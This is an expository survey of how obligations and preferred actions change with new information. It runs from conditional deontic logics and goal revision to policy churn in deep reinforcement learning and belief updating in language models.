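### Looking for a weaker link

One possible repair is to apply the link only to options so specific that an agent can't carry them out in better or worse ways. If the rescuer knows that she objectively ought to block A, she subjectively ought to do so. Muñoz and Spencer accept this restricted link and note that evidential decision theory violates it. In their moral version of Newcomb's problem, someone can rescue either the people in a closed box or those people and ten more in a transparent one. A predictor put a thousand people in the closed box only if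 he expected her to leave the ten. She knows that rescuing both groups saves ten more people whatever he did, but according to evidential decision theory she ought to leave the ten.

But the restricted link rarely applies, because most obligations leave the details open. It also misses some clear cases. Suppose an avalanche has trapped a hundred climbers in cave C or cave D, with even odds. If the rescue team goes to the wrong cave first, fifty of them will freeze. Another ten will die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles. The team's leader doesn't know which cave to choose, but she should obviously send the snowmobiles. The original link gives this answer, but the restricted link doesn't apply because "send snowmobiles" leaves the choice of cave open.

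Muñoz and Spencer's best replacement rule is based on the value of outcomes instead of the objective "ought". Under this rule, an agent should do something if she knows that it will turn out better than any alternative, or that it makes things better whatever else she independently chooses. Snowmobiles save ten more climbers whichever cave the team visits first, so the leader should send them. Blocking a shaft makes things better only if the rescuer picks the right one, so the rule doesn't require it. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that the objective "ought" has no special authority over an agent who knows what it requires, and that the values behind it explain what she should do.

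Even this rule can fail if one choice influences another. Suppose the leader's record shows that she picks the empty cave 90 per cent of the time when she sends snowmobiles, because she unconsciously wants to send them there, but only half the time when she doesn't. With snowmobiles, the team saves a hundred climbers if it goes to the right cave first and fifty if it doesn't, for an average of 55. Without them, it saves ninety or forty, for an average of 65. She should leave the snowmobiles behind, although they would help at either cave. The sure-thing principle has the same limit. Muñoz and Spencer suggest restricting their rule to choices that the agent believes are probabilistically independent.

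## Logics of obligation under changing beliefs

The miners puzzles concern what an agent ought to do in a single decision. Deontic logicians also want general rules for how an obligation depends on a condition and what happens to it when someone learns that the condition holds. The classic rule for conditional obligations doesn't include belief, but later systems have added it in several ways.

### Hansson's conditional

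In 1969 the philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed that a conditional obligation describes the best worlds in which its condition is true. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, write his clause as

O(φ | ψ) if and only if Max(ψ) ⊆ φ

Here O(φ | ψ) means "given ψ, φ is obligatory", and Max(ψ) is the set of the best of the worlds in which ψ is true. The clause requires φ to be true in all of them. An unconditional obligation is whatever is true in the best worlds overall.

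A standard example, published by James Forrester in 1984, is a legal system that forbids all murder but treats violent murder as worse than gentle murder. The best worlds are those in which Smith doesn't murder Jones, followed by those in which he murders him gently, then those in which he murders him violently. Smith therefore ought not to murder Jones. If we learn that he will, only the worlds with a murder remain, and the best of these are those in which it is gentle, so given that Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently. Learning of the murder changes which obligation applies without changing the order of the worlds. If we learn that the murder will be violent, the remaining worlds are all equally bad, so the law gives no further guidance.

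The change happened because the news ruled out every world that had been best. If a best world survives, it stays best, because removing other worlds can't put anything above it. If any two worlds can also be compared, the best remaining worlds are exactly the old best worlds that survived, so every existing obligation stays in force and new ones may be added. Under Hansson's clause, an obligation can therefore lapse only when the news rules out every best world.

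Charlow calls this rule Stability, and serious information dependence violates it. In the mine example, all ten miners survive in the best worlds, so Hansson's clause implies that the rescuer ought to block whichever shaft they are in. The clause also implies, oddly, that one ought to leave one's umbrella at home on a cloudy day, however likely rain is. Even if carrying it is only a slight nuisance and getting soaked is much worse, in the best cloudy worlds it doesn't rain and the umbrella is at home.

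### The best of the normal worlds

Craig Boutilier added belief by ranking worlds twice, by goodness and by normality. On his definition, as van Benthem and Liu present it in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, φ is the ideal goal given ψ if φ is true in the best of the most normal ψ-worlds. If it normally rains on cloudy days, the most normal cloudy worlds are all wet, so one ought to take the umbrella.

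Good news, as well as bad, can now end an obligation. Someone who expects rain on a cloudy day ought to take an umbrella. If she learns that the day will stay dry, she rules out all the worlds she considered most normal. In the best of the remaining worlds she leaves the umbrella behind, so she is no longer obliged to take it.

But the definition doesn't take risk into account. If wet and dry cloudy days are equally normal, the best of the most normal worlds are dry ones without an umbrella, so the agent should leave it at home even though it may rain. If the two shafts are equally normal places for the miners to be, the rescuer again ought to block the shaft they are in. Stability still holds, because everything the news removes was either less normal or no better than the best of the most normal worlds, so any of those worlds that the news doesn't rule out will remain among the best.

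### Pearl's degrees of surprise

The approach in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 1993) is closer to expected utility theory. Pearl interprets "You ought to do A if C" to mean that once the agent has observed C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it.

The agent doesn't need exact numbers to apply this. She gives each world a degree of surprise κ, which is 0 for a serious possibility and a higher whole number for something less likely. A world with surprise k has a probability of roughly ε^k, where ε is a very small number. She also gives outcomes a utility rank μ. A rank of 1 means very desirable, with a utility of about 1/ε, a rank of −1 means very undesirable, and 0 means bearable. A disaster of rank −2 with surprise 1 therefore matters about as much as a disaster of rank −1 that is a serious possibility. The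 clause is

O(A | C) if and only if μ(A; κ_A(· | C)) > μ(true; κ(· | C))

The left side is the rank the agent can expect if she observes C and then does A. The right side is the rank she can expect if she observes C and leaves A to chance.

Suppose that being in the rain without an umbrella has rank −1 and everything else has rank 0. When it is cloudy, rain is a serious possibility, so leaving the umbrella to chance has rank −1. Taking it has rank 0, so one ought to take it. On a clear day, rain has a surprise of 1, which offsets the rank of −1, and the obligation disappears. If being in the rain without an umbrella had rank −2, the obligation would hold on clear days too.

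The subscript in κ_A, like the do(f) in Pearl's causal sure-thing principle, means that the agent brings A about rather than learns that A is true. Pearl shows why the distinction matters with a conversation between two robots. One complains that the room is too dark, and the other tells it to push the light switch up. When the first replies that the switch is already up, the second tells it to push the switch down.

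At first, the least surprising explanation of the darkness is that the switch is normal and in the down position, so the right advice is to push it up. Once the robot reports that the switch is already up, the only remaining explanation is that the switch works upside down, so the right advice is to push it down. The preference for light over darkness doesn't change. Hansson's clause can't produce even the first advice, because it compares only worlds in which the room is dark, and these are all equally bad. In Pearl's system, considering an action can bring back a world that an observation had excluded, in this case one where the switch is up and the light is on.

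The system also needs an assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Otherwise the second robot might reason that normal switches are less surprising than abnormal ones, and conclude that the switch will probably be normal after the push and the room will stay dark.

Few general principles about obligation hold in Pearl's system, because facts about belief, value and causation can be combined in so many ways, but a version of the sure-thing principle does hold. Pearl concludes that a logic of "ought" separate from belief and causation has little chance of success. His own definition of "ought" must also account for what the agent can control, because it currently implies that someone without an umbrella on a cloudy day ought to stop the rain.

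The main drawback of using ranks instead of numbers is coarseness. Suppose that drowning ten miners has rank −1, and that losing one miner or none has rank 0. When the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking a shaft has rank −1 and blocking neither has rank 0, which is the correct order. If tapping then makes it surprising to degree 1 that the miners are in shaft B, blocking A rises to rank 0 and ties with blocking neither. The ranks therefore explain why blocking A is no longer reckless, but not why it becomes the best action.

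Pearl took his measure of surprise from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory, an account of outright belief and how it changes. In *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, Spohn (2025) argues that ranking theory still lacks a satisfactory account of decision. He considers a 2000 proposal by Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy the only one so far, so by an account of decision he presumably means something fuller than Pearl's orders of magnitude. Spohn modifies Giang and Shenoy's proposal to connect it with conditional deontic logic, and he hopes the result will also be useful in legal theory.

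### Learning a fact and changing a norm

Smith's obligations can also change when the law changes. Van Benthem and colleagues represent a law as a list of standards in order of importance. For Smith, the list is "don't murder Jones", followed by "if you murder Jones, do it gently". The list determines how good each world is. They prove that Smith's obligations are always the same whether we find them by looking at the best worlds still possible or at the most important standard he can still meet.

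Suppose the law at first banned only murder, so that all murders were equally bad. When the legislature adds the second standard, a ban on violent murder, the worlds with a violent murder drop below all the others. Nobody has learned anything about Smith, and no world has been ruled out, but he now has an obligation to be gentle if he murders Jones. The general operation, called an upgrade, moves every world that meets a new standard above every world that doesn't, and keeps the old order within each group.

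Van Benthem and Liu compare several events of this kind. A reliable announcement removes worlds, while a strong command is an upgrade, which reorders them. A suggestion is weaker and only cancels any preference the agent had for worlds that go against it. Learning a fact can make an obligation lapse only by ruling out best worlds, whereas a command can demote a best world that is still possible. For example, if a new law requires Smith to report to the police every week, the worlds in which he harms nobody but stays at home are no longer among the best.

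This difference is not a reliable test of whether an agent's norms have changed, because a best world can be demoted without being ruled out even when the norms stay the same. In the rescuer's case, two spells of tapping demote the world in which the miners are in A and she blocks neither shaft, without ruling it out or changing her values. To count the tapping only as information, we have to let her beliefs help determine which worlds are ideal, or rank her actions instead of the worlds. Van Benthem and Liu acknowledge that some situations can be modelled either as a change of information or as a change of preference, and they leave open how the two descriptions are related.

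Knowing how an agent ranks worlds also isn't enough to predict how the ranking will change when someone repeals a norm. Van Benthem and Liu note that the effect of deleting the most important standard depends on the list of standards itself. For example, reversing the order of Smith's two standards doesn't change the ranking of worlds. No murder is still best because it meets both, and gentle murder is still second because it meets one. But if the legislature repeals the top standard of the original list, only "if you murder Jones, do it gently" remains, which ranks gentle murder no lower than no murder. If it repeals the top standard of the reversed list, the ban on murder remains, which still ranks no murder above gentle murder.

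### Obligations based on expected utility

In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) use numerical probabilities to define obligation. Stit (short for "seeing to it that") logic describes an action by what it guarantees. Each possible history of the world has a value, and an action's expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by the agent's probabilities given everything she knows. She ought to see to it that φ if, in every situation she can't tell apart from her own, every action with the highest expected utility results in φ.

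Their example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic will kill him unless his stomach is empty. He ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but a mistake in his chart hides this from the doctor. The values are:

| Action | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the doctor's probability that the patient's stomach is empty is 0.9. Giving the anaesthetic has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she ought to give it, and the patient dies because he has eaten. If she had learned about the meal, giving it would have been worth −1 and she ought to have withheld it. The obligation reverses when her probability falls below one half. With a more realistic value of −100 for killing the patient, it would reverse below about 0.99, so 0.9 would not have justified the injection.

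This definition gives the right answers in the mine example, including the change at 0.9, because the rescuer made the same comparison of averages.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic also has two other oughts. One depends on the actual situation, so the doctor objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic, although she doesn't know it. The other, based on dominance, rules out an action only if some alternative is at least as good in every situation she considers possible and better in at least one. It rules out neither giving nor withholding the anaesthetic, since each is better in one of the two situations. Only the ought based on expected utility requires her to give the anaesthetic, and in this sense she always knows what she ought to do. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think this is a good reason to excuse her, even though she caused the death.

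Dominance and expected utility can conflict. Suppose that if the patient's stomach is empty, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1, and that if the stomach is full, both are worth 0. Giving the anaesthetic is never worse and sometimes better, so it dominates. But the doctor's probabilities take account of everything she knows, including which action she is performing. If the probability of an empty stomach is 0.1 given that she gives the anaesthetic and 0.9 given that she withholds it, then giving it has an expected utility of 0.2 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.9, so she ought to withhold it if obligation is defined by expected utility.

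This case has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The definition follows evidential decision theory, whereas under causal decision theory the doctor should give the anaesthetic. The rest of the logic doesn't depend on which theory is used, and someone who prefers the causal theory could use probabilities that don't take her action into account.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give a complete set of axioms for the logic and report that it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any formula is valid. They hope that such systems will help test the ethical behaviour of AI by automated proof. Such a test would need the agent's probabilities and the values of the possible outcomes as well as a record of its actions, because the same injection can be obligatory under one set of beliefs and forbidden under another.

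### Which obligations survive learning

New information can always overturn an obligation based on expected utility, unless one action is best whatever the facts turn out to be. If the probability that the miners are in A is 0.985, the rescuer ought to block A, but a reliable report that they are in B would reverse this. An obligation based on dominance is more durable. If an action is strictly better than every alternative in every situation the agent considers possible, it remains best when the agent rules out some of those situations.

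In the modified anaesthetic case, giving the drug is better than withholding it only if the patient's stomach is empty. If the doctor learns that it is full, both actions are worth 0 and the obligation lapses. But nothing the doctor could learn about the stomach would make withholding the drug the dominant action, so this information can remove the obligation but not reverse it.

Dominance makes obligations durable, but it does not always settle what to do. At the mine, none of the three actions (blocking A, blocking B and blocking neither) is better than another in every situation, so dominance rules out none of them. An agent that recognised only obligations that no further news could defeat would have no reason to prefer blocking neither, the safe action, to a gamble with ten lives. Dominance also protects an obligation only against news that rules out situations. If the rescuer learns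 of a clay wall that she had never considered, an action that was better in every situation she had considered may not be better in the new one.

### Stable oughts and changing goals

A different way to make obligations durable is to keep a few basic ones fixed and let the rest depend on circumstances. Klein and Marra (2020), in *From Oughts to Goals*, start from enkrasia, the principle that someone who believes she ought to do something should make it a goal in her plan. They separate three things that ordinary language tends to run together. Basic oughts are the obligations she starts with, and these can conflict. Goals are basic oughts that she has committed herself to achieving, so they have to be jointly possible. Derived oughts are whatever she must do to achieve all her goals:

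φ is a derived ought if and only if φ is true in every available course of events that achieves all her goals.

Suppose an agent ought to repay Ann ten euros today and has also promised to go to the cinema with Barbara. The agent can't afford both, and repaying Ann is more important, so only that becomes a goal. The agent can reach Ann's house by bus or by car. The derived oughts are therefore to take the bus or the car, and not to go to the cinema.

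She then learns that the car won't start, so she ought to take the bus. Later she finds that Ann lives within walking distance, so she is no longer obliged to take the bus. Finally she finds some extra money at home. She no longer has to avoid the cinema, and going there with Barbara becomes a second goal. Throughout, she ought to repay Ann and ought to keep her promise to Barbara. Derived obligations can therefore appear or disappear as new information arrives, even when the basic obligations stay the same.

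Klein and Marra consider only news about which courses of events are available, and they assume rather than prove that such news does not change the basic oughts. Their results are about goals, which are less stable than one might expect.

An agent in the model chooses her goals by comparing sets of basic oughts that she could fulfil together. Of two sets, she prefers the one that contains the most important ought they don't share. Suppose she ought to repay Ann, visit her aunt and be home by six, in that order of importance. At first she can't both repay Ann and visit her aunt, but she can repay Ann and be home by six, so those are her goals. Then a neighbour offers her a lift, which lets her repay Ann and visit her aunt, but only if she gets home late. She adopts the visit as a goal and gives up being home by six, although she could still achieve it. Gaining an option can therefore remove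 an achievable goal. Losing an option can also add a goal, since being home by six becomes a goal again if the neighbour withdraws the offer.

Klein and Marra prove that gaining options never removes any of an agent's goals if her original goals had no gaps, meaning that every basic ought more important than one of her goals was also a goal. The agent in the example had a gap because she had skipped the visit. They also prove that losing options can never leave an agent with all her old goals plus new ones.

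An agent might instead keep her goals as close as possible to the ones she already has. This seems to fit philosopher Michael Bratman's idea, which Klein and Marra adopt, that a commitment should survive small changes in what one knows. It also resembles resolute choice, since her earlier decisions influence what she does now. But her goals then depend on the order in which she hears things.

Suppose an agent ought to visit the bank, the library and the chemist, and has three routes, each passing a different two of them. She plans to visit the bank and the library. Then she hears that the route past both is closed, so she switches to the bank and the chemist. When she learns that the first route was open after all, she has no reason to switch back, because her new goals are still achievable and she can't add the library to them. Her goals have changed even though her options are the same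 as at the start.

An agent that works out her goals afresh each time would return to the bank and the library. Her goals would depend only on her oughts, their order of importance and her present options, but she would change plans more often. Klein and Marra show that no rule of minimal change can avoid dependence on history in a case like the three routes. Whether this dependence is worse than more frequent changes of plan depends on how often the agent receives false reports and how much effort replanning takes. Their model can't settle this because it records only whether a course of events is available, not how probable it is.

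## How rankings change while an agent is being trained

Klein and Marra's agent changes her goals when she hears something about a car or a route. A neural network in training can change how it ranks actions in one situation because of experience in another. This happens so often that a reversed ranking during training is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the situation the ranking applies to.

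### How a network stores a ranking

In value-based reinforcement learning, an agent ranks each action a in a situation s by Q(s, a), its network's estimate of the total reward to come after taking that action. The greedy action is the one ranked first. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The program stores its experience in a memory called a replay buffer. To train the network, it draws a small random batch of past steps and compares each estimate with a target:

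target = reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation)

If the estimate is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best action in the next situation has an estimate of 6, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the estimate is 1.94 too low. The program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce such errors. It usually calculates the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it updates only occasionally to keep learning stable.

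### The action-gap condition

Errors in the estimates don't always change the greedy action. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value, and let a be the best action and b any other. The estimate for a is at least Q(a) − ε, and the estimate for b is at most Q(b) + ε. The estimate for a is therefore certain to be higher if

Q(a) − Q(b) > 2ε.

The action gap is the difference in true value between the best action and the second best. If each estimated value is within ε of the true value and the gap exceeds 2ε, the action with the highest estimated value (the greedy action) is the best one.

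In the mine example, suppose the probability that the miners are in shaft A is 0.8. Blocking neither shaft saves nine miners and blocking A saves eight on average, so the gap is 1. If a network's estimates are within 0.4 of these values, it still ranks the two actions correctly, because the worst case is 8.6 for blocking neither and 8.4 for blocking A. If the errors can reach 0.6, the estimates could be 8.4 and 8.6, and the network would rank blocking A first.

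If a training step changes each action's estimated value by at most δ, and the greedy action leads by more than 2δ, it stays on top. The same argument applies to errors in the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than δ, an action that leads by more than 2δ is the best one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if every estimate is too high by 5, the order is still correct, even when the lead is small.

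Any mistake this condition doesn't rule out is small, because the chosen action can be worse than the best by at most 2ε. But small mistakes can add up over a long task. If the agent loses 2ε at every step, its total discounted loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε when γ is 0.99.

### One update, one state in ten

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reported that in a typical run of DQN, a standard value-based method, on Atari video games, the greedy action changed in 10 per cent of states after about one update. Until then, most researchers seem to have assumed that greedy actions changed slowly. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than fifty practitioners how many updates this much change would take, the median answer was a thousand.

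Schaul and colleagues measured how often a single update changes an agent's greedy action, the one it ranks highest. They compared the network in training with the target network just after a refresh, when the target network is exactly one update behind. They tested both networks on situations drawn from the replay buffer. Across 15 games, the greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of situations per update for DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. The researchers called this policy churn.

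DQN performs about ten million updates, so at this rate it changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state. A Bayesian would very rarely switch back and forth across a gap of any size that many times. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after the program had mastered the game and its score had stopped improving.

In most games, R2D2's greedy actions differed from the original ones only slightly more after a hundred updates than after twenty. The difference generally levelled off at between 20 and 60 per cent of states. This fits the idea that the greedy action switches back and forth in some states and stays the same in others.

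Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations by changing one part of the training at a time:

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on churn |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable actions | Add actions that duplicate others | Little change |
| Changing data | Train on games played by a fixed policy | Still high |
| Changing targets | Also use the rewards that followed as targets | Still high |
| Small action gaps | Use a method that widens the gaps | Much lower |
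| Learning in many layers | Train only the final layer | Much lower |

The results suggest that churn needs both a network in which each update can affect every state and noisy updates from small random batches. Small gaps between the actions' estimated values then make it easy for the noise to change their ranking.

The first test rules out only actions that are interchangeable throughout a game. In Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, many actions are equally good while the ball is high but not when it is low. Late in training, churn was concentrated in states with no action gap, and the network's preferred action changed less and less often in states where the choice mattered. This helps explain how an agent can change its preferred action so often and still play well.

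### Churn as exploration

A learning program has to try actions that it doesn't currently rank first, or it may never discover that they are better. DQN usually explores in this way by choosing a random action a small part of the time. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn also provides some of this exploration, because a program that always takes the action it ranks first still tries different actions if that action keeps changing.

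DoubleDQN still learned well in many games when it stopped making random choices after the first 2 per cent of training. When it also acted on the target network, which changed only once every 7,500 updates, its preferred actions no longer changed rapidly and its performance often collapsed. R2D2 depended more on random choices, and removing them seemed to hurt it in about half the games.

This shows that some change in the greedy action can be useful, but it does not show that changing 10 per cent per update is useful. When the program chose its actions using a copy of the network refreshed about every thousand updates, it kept most of the benefit. The method that widens action gaps also reduced churn, and without random choices it outperformed ordinary DoubleDQN. Schaul and colleagues would prefer a separate mechanism for exploration that researchers could adjust without disturbing learning.

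### How one update reaches other states

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, treat churn mainly as a fault. They define it as the change that an update causes in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. For a small update based on one example, the change in another estimate is approximately

learning rate × error on the example × overlap.

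The overlap measures how far the two estimates depend on the same parameters in the same way. (Formally, it is the dot product of their gradients.)

Suppose a network estimates the value of blocking shaft A as u + x in one flood and u + y in another, where u, x and y are learned parameters. In the first flood, the estimate is 2 too low. With a learning rate of 0.25, training raises u and x by 0.5 each. This raises the estimate for the first flood by 1, but it also raises the estimate for the second by 0.5. If blocking A had been 0.3 behind blocking neither shaft in the second flood, and the update doesn't change the estimate for blocking neither, blocking A is now 0.2 ahead.

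The reversal may be correct even though the network has no new experience of the second flood. If the two floods are alike in the ways that matter, the first is good evidence about the second. A network that never generalized from one situation to another would be useless in new ones. Churn is harmful when two situations share parameters but what the network learned from one doesn't apply to the other.

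### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth argue that these side effects can build on one another. In an actor-critic program, for example, one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, chooses actions. An update to the critic changes its estimates for situations outside the batch. The actor then trains on those estimates, and its update changes its choices in still other situations. The critic's next targets depend on those choices, so they change too. DoubleDQN has no separate actor, but its targets depend on which action it ranks first in the next situation, so a similar loop is possible.

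They derive the bias that churn in one update introduces into the next. They don't prove that this bias must grow over a long run, and leave a theory of the long-term effect to future work. Their claim that the errors can amplify each other is plausible, but it rests largely on what happens when they reduce churn.

### Training against churn

Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. At each update, the program draws a second batch of situations and measures how far the network's outputs for them have moved since the previous update:

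total loss = usual loss + λ × average of (current estimate − previous estimate)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For an actor, the penalty applies to changes in its choices instead of its estimates. The penalty lags by one step because the program can't measure an update's effects before making the update.

As DoubleDQN trained on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the action it ranked highest increasingly differed from the one an earlier copy ranked highest. With enough updates between the two, they differed in more than 20 per cent of states. The CHAIN method reduced this substantially and also raised scores in the set of simplified games.

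CHAIN's gains were larger for some bigger networks. Tang and Berseth tested it with PPO, a method that trains a policy directly, on simulated walking robots. With networks four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average score from about 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PPO discourages updates that move the policy too far, because one large update can make the policy favour actions that looked good only because of noise or a lucky run. But Tang and Berseth point out that PPO restrains changes only for situations in the training batch, so the policy can still move too far in other situations.

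Reducing churn can evidently raise scores for reasons other than the chain effect, so better scores don't show that the chain effect was the problem. CHAIN also helped IQL, which trains its value networks without using the policy's choices, so the loop can't form. Two versions of CHAIN each raised IQL's score in five of six maze tasks, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

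These results are also consistent with the idea that churn helps exploration. In Tang and Berseth's experiments with DoubleDQN, the program still chose actions at random 10 per cent of the time after the early stages, compared with 1 per cent in the standard setting of Schaul and colleagues, so churn was less necessary as a source of variety. Tang and Berseth leave open the question of how churn helps and harms generalisation.

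Lowering the learning rate is a simpler remedy, since smaller updates have smaller side effects. Tang and Berseth conclude that it is no substitute for reducing churn directly, but their results are mixed. Halving the learning rate lowered the score of TD3, an actor-critic method, from 4,059 to 2,775 on one walking task. For DoubleDQN, it raised the score from 15.1 to 19.3 in one game and from 49.2 to 55.8 in another.

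### Later work on churn

Agents trained on one task after another often lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn grows as plasticity declines, so an agent can reverse its choices more and more while becoming worse at learning. They trace both to the network's gradients becoming more alike, which makes an update meant for one situation increasingly affect others. A version of CHAIN adapted to this setting outperformed related methods in most of 24 environments. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by changing the network to combine a fixed pathway with one that can learn.

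Another approach is to change the policy less often. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a version of PPO that keeps a policy fixed until its value estimates have settled. In a small four-room maze, this version changed its policy only 40 times in 195 rounds and found the best route. Ordinary PPO overestimated the value of one area because of churn and ended with a weak policy there. The result illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence about larger tasks.

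Rankings can also differ between two training runs. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) study policies that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and a higher "temperature" T makes the choice more random. They prove that two such policies stay close if T is large compared with the biggest difference between their value estimates.

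Suppose an agent from one training run values two actions at 9.1 and 8.9, and an agent from another run values them at 8.9 and 9.1. Their greedy actions differ. But if they choose actions by softmax with temperature T = 1, the first agent chooses the first action 55 per cent of the time and the second agent chooses it 45 per cent of the time, so they behave almost alike even though their rankings disagree.

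A training run normally has no access to other runs, so Hussing and colleagues estimate the disagreement between runs by training two critics in the same run. Across 18 simulated control tasks, their method reduced differences in behaviour between runs by up to a factor of a hundred and cut the variance of scores by about half, although the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn.

### Language models trained by reinforcement

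A language model's actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) it chooses one at a time, and it ranks them by probability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares models' next-token probabilities on the same text before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 83 per cent of positions with a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98 per cent with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method. Training the model to imitate written answers changed the probabilities at many more positions.

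The few changes mattered a great deal. As the original model wrote, replacing a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's answers removed the gains. Early choices may be especially important. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that giving an untrained model an effective opening matched about 100 steps of reinforcement learning for one model and 50 for another.

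The action-gap condition suggests that training should most easily reverse choices where the leading tokens are nearly tied. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly found that, on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning changed a token's probability more when the original model was more uncertain about that token, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Half the total change came from 5 per cent of tokens. But the Qwen team found that DAPO also changed some predictions the original model had been confident about, so uncertainty isn't the whole explanation.

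These figures compare a model before training with the same model afterwards, so a choice that reversed repeatedly but ended where it began would count as unchanged. They therefore don't show that language models have little churn. A measurement comparable to the one on Atari would compare the model's top token before and after each update, on text outside the training batch.

### Telling new evidence from a side effect

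When a greedy action changes, someone can first check whether the situation was in the training batch. If it wasn't, the change is churn by Tang and Berseth's definition, but it may still be a sound generalisation. If it was, the change may reflect one lucky outcome. The overlap formula shows which training examples moved the estimate. In the flood example, the whole increase of 0.5 came from the first flood, so the next thing to check is whether that flood is relevant to the second.

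A researcher can also check a reversal by saving the network, training several copies on different random batches from the same experience, and counting how many make the same reversal. If nearly all of them do, the reversal probably reflects the experience as a whole. If only some do, it probably depends on which examples the program drew. Even when the copies agree, they could all be making the same bad generalisation, because they start with the same parameters.

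The researcher can test whether the new ranking is better by trying both actions many times from the same situation, following the same policy afterwards and comparing the average rewards. This is practical in a simulator but can require many trials when the gap is small. If total rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and the true gap is 0.2, it takes about 800 trials of each action for the gap to reach twice its standard error. With a gap of 2, eight trials of each are enough. A reversal that passes this test is an improvement, even if it happened for a bad reason.

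## How language models change their choices when given evidence

Once training ends, a language model's parameters stay fixed, but its choices still depend on the text in its prompt. Researchers can add evidence to the prompt and see whether the model switches to a different action. They can learn little from a switch alone, because the model may have changed its belief too much or too little for the evidence, or its choice may not follow from its belief. It may also switch just as often without new evidence.

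### Too much movement in laboratory searches

In September 2026, Akke and colleagues reported tests of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to find the best candidate in a large set using few experiments. One set contained 1,728 ways of running a chemical reaction, which differed in temperature, concentration, solvent, base and ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst's metal atom). In each of ten rounds, the model picked five candidates and received their results from existing data. Other tasks involved proteins, short peptides and materials for solar cells.

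The researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the tested model's written reasoning in each round and estimate the probability it assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best candidate. They then compared belief movement with the fall in uncertainty, as Augenblick and Rabin had done for human forecasters. They also checked whether high beliefs tended to fall at the next update and low ones to rise. A coherent agent's beliefs are a martingale, so they have no such tendency.

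All five models over-reacted to the evidence, even when the prompt replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as makes of car and kinds of tree, so their knowledge of chemistry can't be the only cause. On average, the first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as far as later results did.

Random recording errors can look like over-reaction, so Akke and colleagues estimated their effect and subtracted it. They checked this correction on a simulated Bayesian agent with artificial recording errors. The agent's apparent excess movement was 0.024 per step before the correction and indistinguishable from zero after it.

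The correction doesn't remove systematic errors, though. Suppose a model's real belief is 0.8 and is equally likely to move to 0.6 or 1, which is coherent because the average is still 0.8. If GPT-5-mini records the 0.8 as 0.95, the 0.6 as 0.7 and the 1 correctly, the recorded belief falls from 0.95 to an average of 0.85, and the coherent model appears to overreact. This could have happened, because the recorded beliefs were overconfident and the researchers couldn't tell whether the tested models or GPT-5-mini was responsible.

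They found the same over-reaction when they estimated beliefs from how often each option appeared in the model's chosen experiments. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because choices can change more than the beliefs behind them. A small change in belief near a threshold can completely change the best action, as it did for the rescuer at the mine.

### Updates that shrink during a game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found models making the opposite error. In one task, a model repeatedly plays a game against an opponent who chooses A or B at random. The prompt lists the earlier moves and the two types the opponent could be. For example, the first type might play A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. If the odds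 start even, one play of A should raise the probability of the second type to about 0.69.

The researchers measured changes of belief in log-odds, where Bayes' rule requires

change = log [P(move | second type) / P(move | first type)].

They calculated the correlation between the actual and required changes, and the slope of the line relating them. A slope of 1 means beliefs move by the right amount, and a slope below 1 means they move too little. With a slope of 0.5, the probability in the example would rise only to 0.6.

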